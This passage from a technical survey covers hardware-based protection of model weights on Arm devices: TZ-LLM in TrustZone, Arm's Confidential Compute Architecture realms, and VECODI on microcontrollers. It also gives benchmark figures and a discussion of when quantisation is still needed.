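Wang and colleagues run language models with up to 8 billion weights in the secure world with their system TZ-LLM. They considered second translation tables like ASGARD's, but found these slowed ordinary programs by 2.0% on average and up to 9.8% while the protection was on. The tables also don't stop other devices from reading memory, which is why ASGARD needs its IOMMU code.

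TZ-LLM therefore uses TrustZone's own filter, which can protect only contiguous stretches of memory. Linux reserves a large region at boot but lets ordinary programs use it as long as their data can be moved. When the trusted application needs memory, Linux moves the data out, and the secure world's operating system extends the secure region over the freed space. The secure region grows and shrinks only at one end, so it stays contiguous. This suits a neural network, which can load its layers in order and release them in reverse.

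Loading also avoids the second copy that doubled a layer's memory in the OP-TEE tests at Northwestern. Linux reads the encrypted weights from storage into the new memory while that memory still belongs to the normal world. The secure world then protects the memory, and the trusted application decrypts the weights there.

A second region holds the activations and the model's record of the text so far, which grows as the model writes.

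### Loading weights while the model computes

Starting Llama-3-8B from scratch in the simplest way delays the model by 11.6 seconds. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, freeing memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds. Reading 8 GB from storage accounts for most of the rest, about 4 seconds.

TZ-LLM overlaps most of this work with the computation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so it is always predictable which weights will be needed next. While the accelerator computes layer 1, the processor can decrypt layer 2 and the storage drive can read layer 3.

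The processor also frees memory and does the calculations the accelerator doesn't handle, so it often has several jobs waiting. If a calculation is ready, the processor does that first. Otherwise it does the loading job needed by the earliest waiting layer. Wang and colleagues split decryption and memory allocation into small pieces so that an urgent calculation can interrupt them. The overlap cut the delay by up to 31.7%, and allowing interruptions cut it by up to another 16.2%.

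After the model has answered, the trusted application can keep the first layers in secure memory until the normal world needs the space. It then starts processing the next prompt with those layers while the others load. It also restores a saved copy of its initial state instead of starting from scratch.

### Sharing the accelerator between two worlds

Ordinary apps need the accelerator too, so TZ-LLM has to share it between the normal and secure worlds. The full Linux driver and its dependencies total more than 60,000 lines of code, and switching between two complete drivers takes 32 ms. Wang and colleagues therefore left scheduling and power management in the normal world and put a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world, which only starts jobs and handles their completion.

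For each secure job, the normal-world driver keeps an empty placeholder in its queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver does the following:

1. It checks that the job is one it issued and that it is next in sequence.
2. It blocks the normal world from the accelerator's controls.
3. It waits for any normal-world job to finish.
4. It gives the accelerator access to secure memory and starts the job.

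If the fourth step came before the third, a job from a malicious app could still be running when the accelerator gained access to the weights.

### Time to the first word and writing speed

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a 16 GB board with a chip closely related to the one used for ASGARD. They measured the delay before the model produces its first token (a word or word fragment) and how fast it generates tokens after that. They mainly compared TZ-LLM with a simple secure-world version and an unprotected version that also overlaps loading with computation. They also tested an unprotected version with all the weights already in memory.

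| Compared with | Delay to the first token | Writing speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure world, loading from scratch, processor only | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Normal world, loading from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Normal world, weights already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two benchmarks, an overhead of 2.5–3.7 times on the third | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The reduction of up to 90.9% depends on a weak baseline, and most of it comes from using the accelerator. Without the accelerator, the processor took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. The accelerator is 12.5 times as fast, so it takes about 13 seconds.

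Loading the weights adds more overhead when the prompt is short. Loading Llama-3-8B takes about 9 seconds, most of which can overlap with computation when the prompt needs 13 seconds of it. A 32-token prompt needs only about a second of computation, so the user waits for the storage drive. For short prompts, the overhead compared with weights already in memory reached 8.5 times. The benchmark with the largest overhead in the table, a set of chat conversations, also had the shortest prompts.

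TZ-LLM compared worst with the unprotected version that loads from storage on medium-length prompts. At 128 tokens, it took 22.2% to 55.3% longer because decrypting weights and freeing memory competed with the calculations for the processor. Ordinary programs ran up to 6.7% slower while the model processed its prompt.

### What these models would need at full precision

TZ-LLM enlarges secure memory, but its tests also relied on compression, because all four models had 8-bit weights. The 16-bit and 32-bit sizes below are approximate, calculated by doubling and quadrupling the reported 8-bit sizes.

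| Model | 8 bits, as tested | 16 bits | 32 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 GB | 2 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3 GB | 7 GB | 13 GB |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 3.7 GB | 7 GB | 15 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.9 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |

At 16 bits, Llama-3-8B would take up all the board's memory, leaving none for Linux. At 32 bits, it would need twice what the board has, and more than the 24 GB that Wang and colleagues give as the maximum for ordinary phones. TZ-LLM keeps all the weights in memory while the model generates text, so it can't avoid this by loading them in pieces.

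Quantising the weights to 4 bits instead of 8 would halve their size again, to about 4 GB. Freeing memory and reading and decrypting the weights would then take about 4.6 seconds instead of 9.1, which would help most with short prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that secure memory still has to grow and shrink even with smaller models, because permanently reserving 4 GB would take up a quarter of the board's memory.

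### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), part of the Armv9-A processor design, builds this flexibility into the hardware. It has four worlds instead of two (Mordaunt, 2026, *Confidential Computing on Arm*). CCA keeps the normal and secure worlds and adds a realm world, which runs protected virtual machines called realms, and a root world, which contains the small program that controls the boundaries between them.

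A table records which world each page of physical memory belongs to, and only the root world can change the table. The hardware checks it at every access, including those by devices such as accelerators. To create a realm, the main operating system hands over ordinary pages, and the root world reassigns them to the realm world in the table. When the realm shuts down, the system wipes the pages and returns them.

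A network in a realm could therefore use as much memory as the device can spare. Unlike ASGARD, CCA also keeps the secure world from reading the protected memory, and according to Moon and colleagues it encrypts that memory to protect it from someone probing the chips. They expect each exit from a realm to take longer than an exit in ASGARD, so reordering a network to avoid exits should help more.

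CCA would also help trusted applications. *Arm CCA will put confidential compute in the hands of every developer*, Arm's announcement as republished by Cambridge Network, describes Dynamic TrustZone, an extension that removes the need to dedicate memory to TrustZone.

CCA hardware now exists, but in data centres. Moon and colleagues had no CCA chip to test when they published in early 2025. Microsoft has since built CCA into its Cobalt 200 server processor, and Nori (2026), in *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*, reports that customers can rent virtual machines that run on it. They may not be able to create realms, however, because that also requires software support. In July 2026, developers were still adding code to Linux for assigning devices to realms.

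No phone or embedded board with CCA appears to be on sale. Wang and colleagues write that mobile devices have no hardware for confidential virtual machines. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), realms protect only what runs on the processor, not the memory of a separate graphics card, though research prototypes have connected them to accelerators.

### Inference outside the secure world of a microcontroller

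None of these designs works on a microcontroller, which has no virtual memory and so can't run this kind of hypervisor. In VECODI, Kiri and colleagues instead run the inference code in the normal world and use a small amount of secure-world code to protect it while it runs.

The method relies on the fact that secure-world software can change which memory is secure while the chip runs. It also needs a processor with a single core. VECODI runs a network as follows:

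1. The secure world marks the inference code and a stretch of ordinary RAM as secure, then decrypts the private weights into that RAM.
2. When a request arrives, it checks the user's signature and the number of runs the model's owner has allowed.
3. It turns off interrupts, marks the code and weights as non-secure and starts the inference code.
4. When the code finishes, the secure world erases its working data, marks everything as secure again and turns interrupts back on.

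The weights are in normal memory during the run, but no other program can read them because nothing else can run until the code finishes. The inference code never has secure-world privileges, so a bug in it could leak the model but not the secure world's keys. If the chip resets during a run, the decrypted weights may remain in normal memory, so Kiri and colleagues recommend clearing it at startup.

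Running the same network in the secure world would need 34,865 lines of trusted code, mostly Arm's CMSIS-NN library. VECODI needs 1,523, about 95.6% fewer (Kiri and colleagues). Its trusted code doesn't grow when a developer changes the network or the library.

Protection added 0.83 ms to a running time of 1,160.93 ms, or 0.07%. The comparison is with the same network in the normal world, because its 76 KB of weights didn't fit in the 64 KB of secure RAM. The added time excludes 77 ms to set up the protected memory, which happens only once per session, and 230 ms to sign a proof that the result is genuine. Kiri and colleagues argue that a secure-world version would have to sign its results too.

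The network was a small, already quantised ResNet, and only its last three layers were private, making up 38.6 KB of its 76.4 KB of weights. VECODI can also hide a whole network. Setup time rises steadily with the size of the private weights, so protecting all 76.4 KB would take about 140 ms. The board has 192 KB of normal-world RAM, which would probably leave enough room for activations.

The main drawback is that the chip ignores interrupts for more than a second per image, which is too long for a device that has to react quickly to a sensor or a motor. Kiri and colleagues suggest combining VECODI with an existing method that allows interrupts, but have not built this version.

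### Inference code next to the keys

Kiri and colleagues keep inference code out of the secure world because a bug in it could let an attacker steal the keys stored there or install false updates, either of which would be worse than losing the model.

Wang and colleagues accept that the inference code may have bugs but rely on the secure world's operating system to contain them. TZ-LLM uses llama.cpp to run the model. Each trusted application has its own address space, so llama.cpp can't read another application's keys. The accelerator driver runs without system privileges, and the accelerator can reach only the memory set aside for the model. The changes added 112 lines to an operating system of 17,000 lines.

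This is a good answer for phones and larger boards, as long as the operating system has no exploitable bug. It doesn't carry over to microcontrollers, because separate address spaces depend on virtual memory, which microcontrollers lack. *IP Protection in TinyML*, which ran seven whole networks in a microcontroller's secure world, does not answer the objection.

However, protecting the first layer already brings most of the inference library into the secure world, so protecting more layers adds little to the risk. Compression adds to the risk only if it needs extra routines, as Huffman decoding and sparse formats do.

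### Where compression is still needed

Networks on microcontrollers still need to be compressed. Moving the inference code out of the secure world frees secure RAM, but the weights and activations still have to fit in the chip's memory. Kiri and colleagues' board has 256 KB of RAM in all, the same as the one in *IP Protection in TinyML*, while the small ResNet's weights alone would take about 305 KB at 32 bits. Reducing the precision from 8 bits to 4 would also roughly halve VECODI's setup time for a fully private network.

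Compression is also necessary on many phone-class devices because app developers can't change the system software. ASGARD needs a modified hypervisor, and TZ-LLM needs changes to both Linux and the secure world's operating system. A device's manufacturer can make these changes, but a developer who only writes apps for it can't. Some older boards are also unsuitable because they don't put every device that reads memory directly behind an IOMMU, as Protected KVM requires. Without that protection, a malicious peripheral could read the weights.

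On a device that can run ASGARD or TZ-LLM, a developer can hide an entire ordinary image network without compressing it. Quantisation is still worthwhile because it leaves more memory for other programs and cuts the time to load and decrypt the weights. For language models it is close to essential because of their size at 16 and 32 bits.

The accelerator also limits which methods are practical. Rockchip's compiler and runtime are closed-source, and developers can't change the order of operations, so Moon and colleagues had to write their own tool to split the networks and their own program to run the parts. Developers probably can't add a sparse format or a table of shared weights to Rockchip's software either. Removing whole channels should still work, because the result is an ordinary smaller network. Quantising to any bit width that the accelerator already supports should work too.
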